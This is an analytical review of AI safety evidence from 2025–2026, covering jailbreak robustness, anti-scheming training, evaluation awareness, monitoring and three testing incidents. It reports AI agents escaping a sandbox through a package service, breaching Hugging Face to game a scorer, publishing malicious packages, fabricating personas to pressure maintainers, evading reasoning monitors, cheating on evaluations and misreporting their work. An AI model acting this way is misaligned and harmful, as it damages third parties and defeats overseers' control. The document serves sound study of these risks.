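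But the institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. The answers its experts extracted were about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Seven hours is also only one working day, which may deter a curious student but is unlikely to deter a well-funded group with its own experts.

The comparison covers only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended fields. Experts usually found it much easier to get answers to malicious requests on other subjects, and some systems answered a few such requests without any jailbreak. Even some recent releases gave way to basic attacks that anyone can look up. The institute says progress can seem rapid or very muted depending on which systems and subjects one measures. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, summarises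 the findings cheerfully, saying that "huge strides are being made", though the same sentence adds that every system remains vulnerable.

Bengio wrote in the *Second Key Update* that some evidence suggested getting round safeguards was becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them, which seems to conflict with the institute's result. His main example is an attack on training data, in which as few as 250 malicious documents can make a model misbehave when given a particular prompt. The institute measured attacks on finished systems and found that the attacker's costs rose sharply. It did not publish what the developers spent to achieve this, so the relative cost could have moved either way.

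OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks and prompt injections than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, after internal and external testing. The overview gives no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement is.

The 2026 judgement that attackers "still succeed at a high rate" was roughly accurate about whether safeguards hold up. The 2025 summary's claim that attackers need only low to moderate effort was fair when it appeared. By late 2025 it was too pessimistic about the best-defended systems, though still true of many others.

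### Layered safeguards and open-weight models

The institute says the progress on biological misuse came after several companies added more layers of protection, including new safety training, monitors that check conversations as they happen, and faster repair of known weaknesses. This is encouraging for defence in depth, but the comparison of two systems was not an experiment on layering. The systems may have differed in many ways, so the result doesn't show which layer caused the improvement.

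A proper test would attack the same model when it is protected by each layer alone and then by all the layers together, to see how often the layers miss the same attacks. In the *Second Key Update*, Bengio cites research in which attackers got past several layers by designing attacks for each one, so layers that work well together against ordinary users may not do so against determined attackers.

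According to the reports, layering "can" offer much stronger protection. The evidence supports that wording, so the reports were about right on whether the method holds up, provided that readers don't take them to mean that layering does offer such protection.

According to the update, techniques for reducing the risks of open-weight models "remain immature". In the studies that Bengio cites, researchers could reverse unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, with fewer than 100 training examples. The UK AI Security Institute found that its experts broke open-weight models about as quickly as poorly defended closed ones.

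Filtering dangerous material out of the training data remains the most promising approach. The institute saw early evidence that filtering can prevent a model from learning harmful skills while leaving useful ones intact, but considers it unclear how precise or effective it will be in practice. The 2026 edition's phrase "fundamental limitations" was therefore about right as a description of how well these safeguards hold up. Filtering has produced real results in research, which the chapter already acknowledged.

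### Alignment training

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained models not to misbehave covertly. This is a harder goal than getting a model to refuse harmful requests, which is what many tests of alignment training check. OpenAI did most of the training and Apollo led the evaluations. Apollo described the work in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), and OpenAI did so in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025).

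The researchers counted "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They wrote a short set of principles that forbids deception and tells the model to refer conflicts to people. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, then learned to cite and apply the principles in their written reasoning before acting. The training covered a narrow range of situations, but the tests were much broader, using 26 evaluations that different researchers had built independently for other kinds of misbehaviour and other settings.

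Covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini, about a thirtyfold reduction in each. The improvement was much smaller in conversations that resemble real use of ChatGPT, where deception, such as claiming to have fixed a user's code without doing so, fell from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent. OpenAI warns that the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because it measured them differently, and says it doesn't fully understand why the second improvement was smaller.

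Some of the improvement may come from evaluation awareness, meaning that the models behave well because they have noticed they are being tested. After the training, o3 mentioned being tested in 4.5 per cent of samples, up from 2.3 per cent, and o4-mini in 5.5 per cent, up from 0.9 per cent. The researchers altered o3's written reasoning to see whether this awareness affected its behaviour. Covert actions rose when they removed its thoughts about being tested and fell when they added such thoughts.

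After training, only 4.5 per cent of o3's samples mentioned a test, so *stated* awareness can explain at most 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points by which its covert actions fell. For o4-mini, it can explain at most 5.5 of 8.4 points. These limits are rough estimates from the published figures, and they don't cover any cases where a model recognised a test without writing that down.

Apollo and OpenAI also tested whether the improvement lasted. When they gave o4-mini further training in skills such as coding, its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3 to 0.8 per cent, still below the original 8.7 per cent. In another experiment, they trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal, sabotaging its successor, before applying the training against deception. The model then mostly stopped pursuing the goal, but under harder testing it sometimes still broke the principles to pursue it.

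They did not test a model that tries to resist the training by pretending to go along with it. Apollo Research considers this important to study, and says the method as tested is not sufficient for future models. In October 2026, Apollo published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, a paper about a Chinese open-weight model that makes the possibility a little less hypothetical.

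An Anthropic project in August 2026 covered more kinds of misbehaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for better training methods. They assigned five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to each of ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour and checked the score.

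The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. Chen and colleagues measured how far each method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The best methods closed from 26 per cent of the gap for sycophancy to 96 per cent for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how people measure success instead of doing what they want. The best method for jailbreaks closed 67 per cent. On a single test, that would, for example, cut the share of attacks that succeed from 60 per cent to about 20 per cent.

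Several precautions make these results more credible. The score combined three to five tests and dropped to zero unless a method improved results on all of them. The researchers rejected methods that significantly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They also kept one test for each failure hidden from the agents, and the leading method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden tests. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

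The agents' best methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on the seven failures for which the researchers had submitted ideas. But the comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

The main weakness is that the main experiments used models with only 2 to 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and leading commercial models are much larger. In one trial closer to a real product, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65 per cent of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. But the agent had been working to improve its score on that same audit, which covered only the ten failures. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the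 gains survive a long period of further training on other tasks.

The word "reliably" in the paper's title means that the agents reliably found improvements. This doesn't contradict the 2025 edition's statement that no method can "reliably prevent" unsafe outputs, because a model isn't reliable in Bengio's sense if a fifth of attacks on it still succeed.

OpenAI's two models of 2026 give a more direct test of training on a leading system, and the results conflict.

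| Test | Who ran it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went beyond the authorised target | OpenAI | 48% of the time | 0% |
| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in over 54,000 simulated coding tasks | OpenAI | Baseline | About half as many |
| Attacked out-of-scope targets in a simulation | UK AI Security Institute | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |

OpenAI concludes from its own tests that Astra is better aligned than Sol, though it acknowledges limitations due to evaluation awareness. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a commentary by the security company Socket, objects that OpenAI's launch announcement left out independent findings that point the other way. OpenAI's longer technical document did describe tests in which Astra created fake identities while attempting simulated attacks on maintainers of widely used software.

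On 28 September the UK AI Security Institute published a simulation of such "supply-chain" attacks, which reach victims through software they depend on. Nobody had asked the models to carry one out. The Next Web gives the rates in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), and adds that the institute used a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

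The result is therefore evidence about the model's training, not about the protected product that customers use. It also can't show how often Astra would do such things in ordinary work. The higher rate might partly reflect greater hacking skill, since a more skilful model can finish attacks that a weaker one would have to abandon. But training is supposed to restrain more skilful models too, and it failed to do so in nearly 30% of runs.

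Critics had already questioned how much OpenAI's coding tests could show. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects general claims about a model's alignment based on counts from everyday tasks, whether OpenAI or Anthropic makes them. The institute's simulation strengthens this objection, because a model that received fewer flags in coding work did worse in an unusual setting.

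Alignment training has worked better in research than a reader of the 2025 edition might have expected. The 2025 sentence about unsafe outputs was about right on whether the training holds up, and the tests of Astra support it. The 2026 edition's milder wording, that developers "still cannot fully prevent" overtly harmful actions, was slightly too hopeful because it suggests a few rare exceptions rather than a rate of 29.2 per cent.

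### Interpretability

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a model's activations down into features. Simple probes trained directly on the activations detected harmful intent in users' requests better than probes that used the autoencoder's features, especially on requests unlike those in the training data. The team then made research on the tool a lower priority. The result doesn't rule out other uses, such as exploring what a model has learned when nobody knows what to look for.

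The simpler probes have done fairly well elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute compared a probe for detecting sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) with a monitor that reads only what the model writes, including its reasoning. On small models, the probe worked well on both easy and hard tasks, but the monitor became less accurate as the tasks got harder.

Both methods became less accurate when the institute tested a larger model on a more complex task that involved software tools. One possible reason is that models make more unintentional mistakes on hard tasks, and a detector can misclassify these as deliberate. The institute had also told the model to underperform. A probe that detects a model following that instruction might miss one that underperforms without being told to.

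Interpretability research has contributed to training as well. Some of the methods Chen and colleagues' agents found against jailbreaks combined ordinary safety training with direct editing of the part of a model's activations that controls refusal. The 67 per cent improvement is for the winning method as a whole, so it doesn't measure how much such editing can achieve alone.

The 2026 edition describes interpretability as "not common or known to be competitive with other evaluation techniques". DeepMind's result supports that judgement for sparse autoencoders. The description slightly understated how well probes work in research, because the institute's probe outperformed an ordinary monitor on small models. It was about right on routine use by developers, and neither experiment shows that a probe still performs well on the largest models.

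### Evaluation

The strongest evidence that evaluation awareness is growing comes from an OpenAI training run unrelated to safety. The run used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers, to improve an experimental model's abilities. According to Apollo Research, the share of samples in which the model explicitly mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.0 per cent early in the run to 20.6 per cent late in it. This is one run at one company, but it suggests that developers may make tests less informative simply by making models more capable.

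Awareness of being tested can also make a model seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a model misbehaves on 10 per cent of the tasks it doesn't recognise as tests, and never on those it does. If it recognises half the tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 5 per cent. If a later version recognises nine tests in ten, they will measure 1 per cent and may report a fivefold improvement, although users would see no change.

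Visible misbehaviour is falling in leading models. In a July 2026 paper on reward-seeking, Apollo researchers asked whether this is because the models have become aligned or because they have got better at doing whatever they think their graders reward. They found that the reinforcement learning used for commercial models increases reward-seeking. This makes good test results harder to interpret, though it doesn't prove that the models behave worse when nobody is grading them.

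Models also cheat on tests of their abilities. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that every model it had tested sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity evaluations, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6 per cent of tests. The institute counts an action as cheating if it serves the goal but is outside the task's scope or explicitly forbidden. Because the tests involve hacking within set limits, the figure is weak evidence of how often a model would break rules in office work.

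The UK AI Security Institute reads the records of its published tests by hand to make sure that cheating hasn't inflated the scores. To the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated without being caught. This check is limited because reviewers can't count attempts they fail to notice.

A model could also hide dangerous abilities by sandbagging. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says that some models can do this when told to, but that testers had not yet caught one doing it without being told to in their runs. That finding supports the criticism that the reports are too speculative, but it isn't conclusive, because the institute's detectors became less accurate on more complex tasks.

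Testing a model on its own, however carefully, may also fail to show how a team of its copies would behave. According to a summary on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, teams of AI agents working towards a common goal produced solutions that were more effective but less aligned than those of individual agents.

Developers have begun to account for some of these problems. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that made a model more aware of being evaluated, although developers can control only for awareness they can detect. OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation before it uses models like Astra internally, and a bad result can block that use.

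The 2026 edition's statement that performance on tests "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk" was about right, and most research since then seems to strengthen it. Tests can still catch a model misbehaving, as the institute's simulation with Astra did.

### Monitoring

The *Second Key Update* is inconsistent about how much monitoring achieves. It says in a heading that monitoring and intervention tools can detect and prevent "many potentially harmful behaviours", but it says "some" in the box of key information at the start of the same chapter.

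Monitors that read a model's written reasoning have been especially useful. Apollo and OpenAI depended on that reasoning to learn why their models took covert actions. They sometimes found the reasoning hard to follow because it ran to many pages and used words in unusual ways. In 2025 OpenAI said the field was unprepared for models that recognise tests and whose reasoning people can't read.

A year later, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on evaluations without detection and sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out certain sabotage tasks.

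OpenAI stresses that the testers had mostly instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. The tests show what the model can do, not how often it would try to evade monitoring. The finding is more credible than OpenAI's claims of improvement because the company was reporting a weakness in its own new product.

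The same document shows that OpenAI relies on monitoring more than before. The company now monitors all external use in which Astra operates software tools, which it says takes significant computing power, and it has a similar system for internal use. Developers have thus made monitoring more routine while one important form of it has become less dependable.

Monitors still catch a lot of misbehavior. When Chen and colleagues checked the records of their automated researchers, they confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. Most of the cheating was simple, such as resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance, and the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that pursued reward more strongly might tamper with the scoring.

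The update's "some" was about right for how well monitoring holds up, but "many" was too optimistic for monitors that read a model's reasoning, at least when a capable model tries to evade them. The UN panel's judgement that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking also looks about right. The tests of Astra weaken the case for one method that a more optimistic panel might have cited, though they don't prove the panel's judgement correct.

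### Guarantees and more capable models

None of these experiments provides a guarantee. The 0.4 per cent rate that Apollo and OpenAI measured for o3 is an average over the situations they chose, and the rate could be higher in others. Some developers now refer to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system will stay within stated limits, an approach borrowed from fields such as aviation. In the update, Bengio describes their use as limited and says that people still dispute whether they suit general-purpose AI. The 2025 statement that no practical technique gives "even approximate guarantees" was about right for the most demanding level of maturity.

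The 2026 edition also calls it "hard to predict" whether safeguards will protect against risks from more capable systems. The UK AI Security Institute has some evidence on this from comparing models' scores on a test of difficult science questions with their resistance to attacks in a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

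Greater capability alone therefore did not make models much safer. The institute thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building and testing them, and on which of its systems it chooses to protect. It also expects weaker developers to reach any given level of capability more cheaply over time, which will make it harder to ensure that every such system has good safeguards. Strong protection on the leading models can delay misuse and give governments and companies time to prepare.

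The 2026 sentence is therefore about right on whether safeguards will hold up. Part of the uncertainty is about companies' future decisions, which experiments on today's models cannot settle.

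## Incidents and developers' disclosures in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. These tests measure how much damage a model could do, so testers usually switch off the classifiers that block hacking in the public product. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about those classifiers but better evidence about the protections that remained, mainly the models' safety training, the sandboxes and the monitoring.

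The conditions differed in other ways, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Present | Present | Present |
| Cyber classifiers | Off | Off | Off |
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got through | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
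| Monitoring | General security alerts | Mostly checks of sample transcripts afterwards | General security alerts |
| Limits in the instructions | One permitted way to solve each task | None on where to look; the model read that it had no internet access | No explicit limits on using the internet |

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running an evaluation called ExploitGym, in which agents try to exploit specific software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, but agents found weaknesses in an internal service that supplied them with software packages and used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and took credentials and private code. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator-level control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

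OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the improvised message board, around 700 of which joined the attack. About 95 per cent ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. As far as the investigators could tell, neither model was a "helpful-only" version, meaning one trained without refusals.

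The agents were trying to get a passing score. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks on the message board were among those 198. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because it might help the group. The incident was therefore a failure of alignment training as well as containment.

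A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That may fairly describe its aims, but the credentials were still stolen.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the message board, but the on-call team advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the package service. The responders took the service offline and fixed the flaws they knew about. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

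Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Its monitoring produced useful information, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the agents' messages were. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* explains. OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack four days later.

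OpenAI traced part of the problem to training. In one case, a model copied the answer it was supposed to work out, and the training process rewarded it for a correct solution. OpenAI's review found that cheating and attempts to probe forbidden systems became more common during the research model's training runs, so safety training had to counteract habits that other training had reinforced.

OpenAI argues that its public products are much safer. In preliminary experiments, it gave agents the standard instructions and software from Codex, its coding product. The agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. It also says that its expanded monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

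These claims are plausible, and Wijk and colleagues think the missing classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. But the investigators did not test these claims, because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside their remit. OpenAI also ran its checks after learning what the agents had done, and the next attack may look different. Even a hundredfold reduction might be too little, because it would still leave seven of 700 attackers, and in July one agent's breakthrough drew in hundreds of others.

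### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that runs some of Anthropic's evaluations, had left internet access open. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, so the models could reasonably treat the first real systems they encountered as part of the exercise.

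It matters more how the models behaved once there was evidence that they were acting on real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had correctly reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before concluding that the target was real and stopping.

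Anthropic thinks this pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautions that the three incidents were not a controlled comparison. They involved different tasks and different clues that the targets were real.

In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported an experiment on how such behaviour might arise. Researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In later simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. None of the publicly available Claude models that Anthropic tested in the same simulations misbehaved as badly. The experiment shows that flawed training can produce this kind of conduct, but not that it caused the three incidents.

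### AISI's test with open internet access

AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

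The agents did not escape the sandbox, which still separated them from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out. AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour.

AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to restrict their use of the internet. It explains that it was not previously clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. AISI, a leading testing body, had therefore expected more from alignment training than it got, and more than the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* gave it reason to expect.

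In some runs, a mistake in the task instructions also led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the test. AISI says this does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes went beyond the test even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

### What the counts can show

An incident proves that a failure is possible. To estimate how often the failure happens, investigators also need to know how many runs under the same conditions did not fail.

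Anthropic's six cases in 141,006 runs work out to about one in 23,500, and AISI's ten in 122 to about one in 12, almost 2,000 times as often. Different test conditions probably explain much of the gap. AISI gave its agents open internet access, while Anthropic counted runs in which Claude could have obtained it, without stating how many actually had a connection. Their criteria also differed, as Anthropic looked for successful break-ins, while AISI included failed attempts to cause harm.

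AISI found that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left behind public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Mythos 5's rate of about a fifth is therefore an unreliable estimate of how often it misbehaves, even under the same conditions.

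The problem is more severe in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but some of the exact figures are not public. The 700 attackers would be 3.5 per cent of 20,000 agents, or 1 per cent of 70,000. Neither percentage is the chance that an agent working alone would attack another company, because these agents recruited one another. Of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. A rate estimate may therefore need to treat the 700 attackers as closer to one event than to 700 independent ones.

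None of these figures applies to ordinary use, where the classifiers are on and few people give agents impossible hacking tasks. AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. But some incidents may have gone unnoticed. Anthropic's earliest cases happened in April, and it found them three months later. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

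The terms of an outside investigation limit what it can establish. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact any non-public information from their report. They believe the report discloses any redaction that was important to their conclusions. They did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. Because they had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

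METR wants future investigations to go further. According to The Decoder, METR's questions include which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

### The withheld model and developers' own assessments

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. GPT-6.1 sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Press accounts do not specify which safeguards were active in the tests. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive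 Than Predecessor'* notes that the original news report did not name them.

The decision is good evidence that evaluation can work. OpenAI found a problem before release and gave up a planned product because of it. Evaluation awareness gives little reason to doubt a bad result like this one.

The decision is less encouraging about alignment training. OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope, but GPT-6.1 fell short on this, so progress in one version did not carry over reliably to the next. The new model did improve in being less inclined to give up on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. The two changes may be related, since OpenAI found in the Hugging Face case that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked.

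Developers also slowed their work in other ways. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the breach and held back certain larger runs for longer. Anthropic had already discarded three days of training in February, after finding that a model had learned to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and, in that time, flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for faults such as broken tasks.

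All of this rests largely on the companies' judgement of their own work. OpenAI ran the tests on GPT-6.1, decided what counted as a pass and chose which results to publish. The decision hurt it commercially, so the bad result is more believable than a claim that a model is safe. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have applied the same standard to a model with milder faults or one it needed more urgently.

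Anthropic's assessment of its own incidents changed substantially in about a month. On 30 July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company was insisting that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. By 31 August it had also identified two alignment failures: motivated reasoning, in which a model may interpret the evidence so that it can go on believing its targets are simulated, and a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. The later account fits the evidence better, especially the four runs in which Opus 4.7 carried on against a target it had recognised as real. Anthropic deserves credit for the change, but someone who relied on its first assessment would have underestimated the problem.

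OpenAI has also disclosed that agents accessed government websites and an experimental model got into an Australian health system's database. It is reviewing what its newer models did during testing and says it may find more cases. In September it halted training of its most capable models on tasks involving external tools, as The Free Press Journal reports.

### Speculation and overselling

The incidents make some official warnings about autonomous agents much less speculative. AISI says the kind of deception it saw, which arises as a by-product of pursuing a task, had until recently been "largely theoretical". After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler judged that the risk was no longer hypothetical, although the disclosures did not establish an industry pattern. One investigator of the Hugging Face attack called it "a major warning shot" in a personal view on the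 blog Planned Obsolescence.

The incidents are unlikely to have been a publicity stunt to show off powerful products, a possibility some commentators raised, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible, and AISI has no model to sell.

The incidents are much weaker evidence for warnings of catastrophe. People regained control each time, and Anthropic saw no sign in its six runs that a model was pursuing a goal of its own. These cases are consistent with the view in the 2026 edition that current systems can't escape human control permanently. A sceptic can therefore accept that agents break rules under pressure and still consider an AI takeover speculative.

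The Hugging Face attack supports the UN panel's judgement that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. The panel published that judgement a week before the agents got back on the internet. The other two cases support it less directly because the agents had no barrier to overcome.

The reports came closest to overselling sandboxing. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues call it an effective way to limit the harm an agent can do. AISI's sandbox did protect the institute's other systems, but OpenAI's agents defeated theirs by attacking a service connected to it. The report should have added that sandboxing is effective only if the agent cannot find flaws in the sandbox or in anything it can reach from inside. Its description was reasonable for the agents of 2025 but too generous for the most capable ones seven months later.

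The incidents do not show that the reports oversold defence in depth, because neither company's tests had the independent layers that defence in depth requires. Anthropic admits it had been relying largely on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI had several controls, but agents could bypass them through the shared package service. Both companies have since added more layers, and nobody yet knows how well the new combinations will work.

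Anthropic's case gives the most support to Dobbe's objection that the reports treat safety too much as a technical property of models. The failure began when two companies misunderstood each other about whether a connection was open. People made similar mistakes elsewhere. OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue, and Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments. Better organisation would have prevented the three break-ins whatever model was running, though a better model might have stopped sooner.

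AISI's case also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to put the main defences outside the model. A maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public was suspicious of it and opened it only in a secure environment. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that developers will send rule-breaking systems back for more work, though the Hugging Face attack came mostly from a model still under test.
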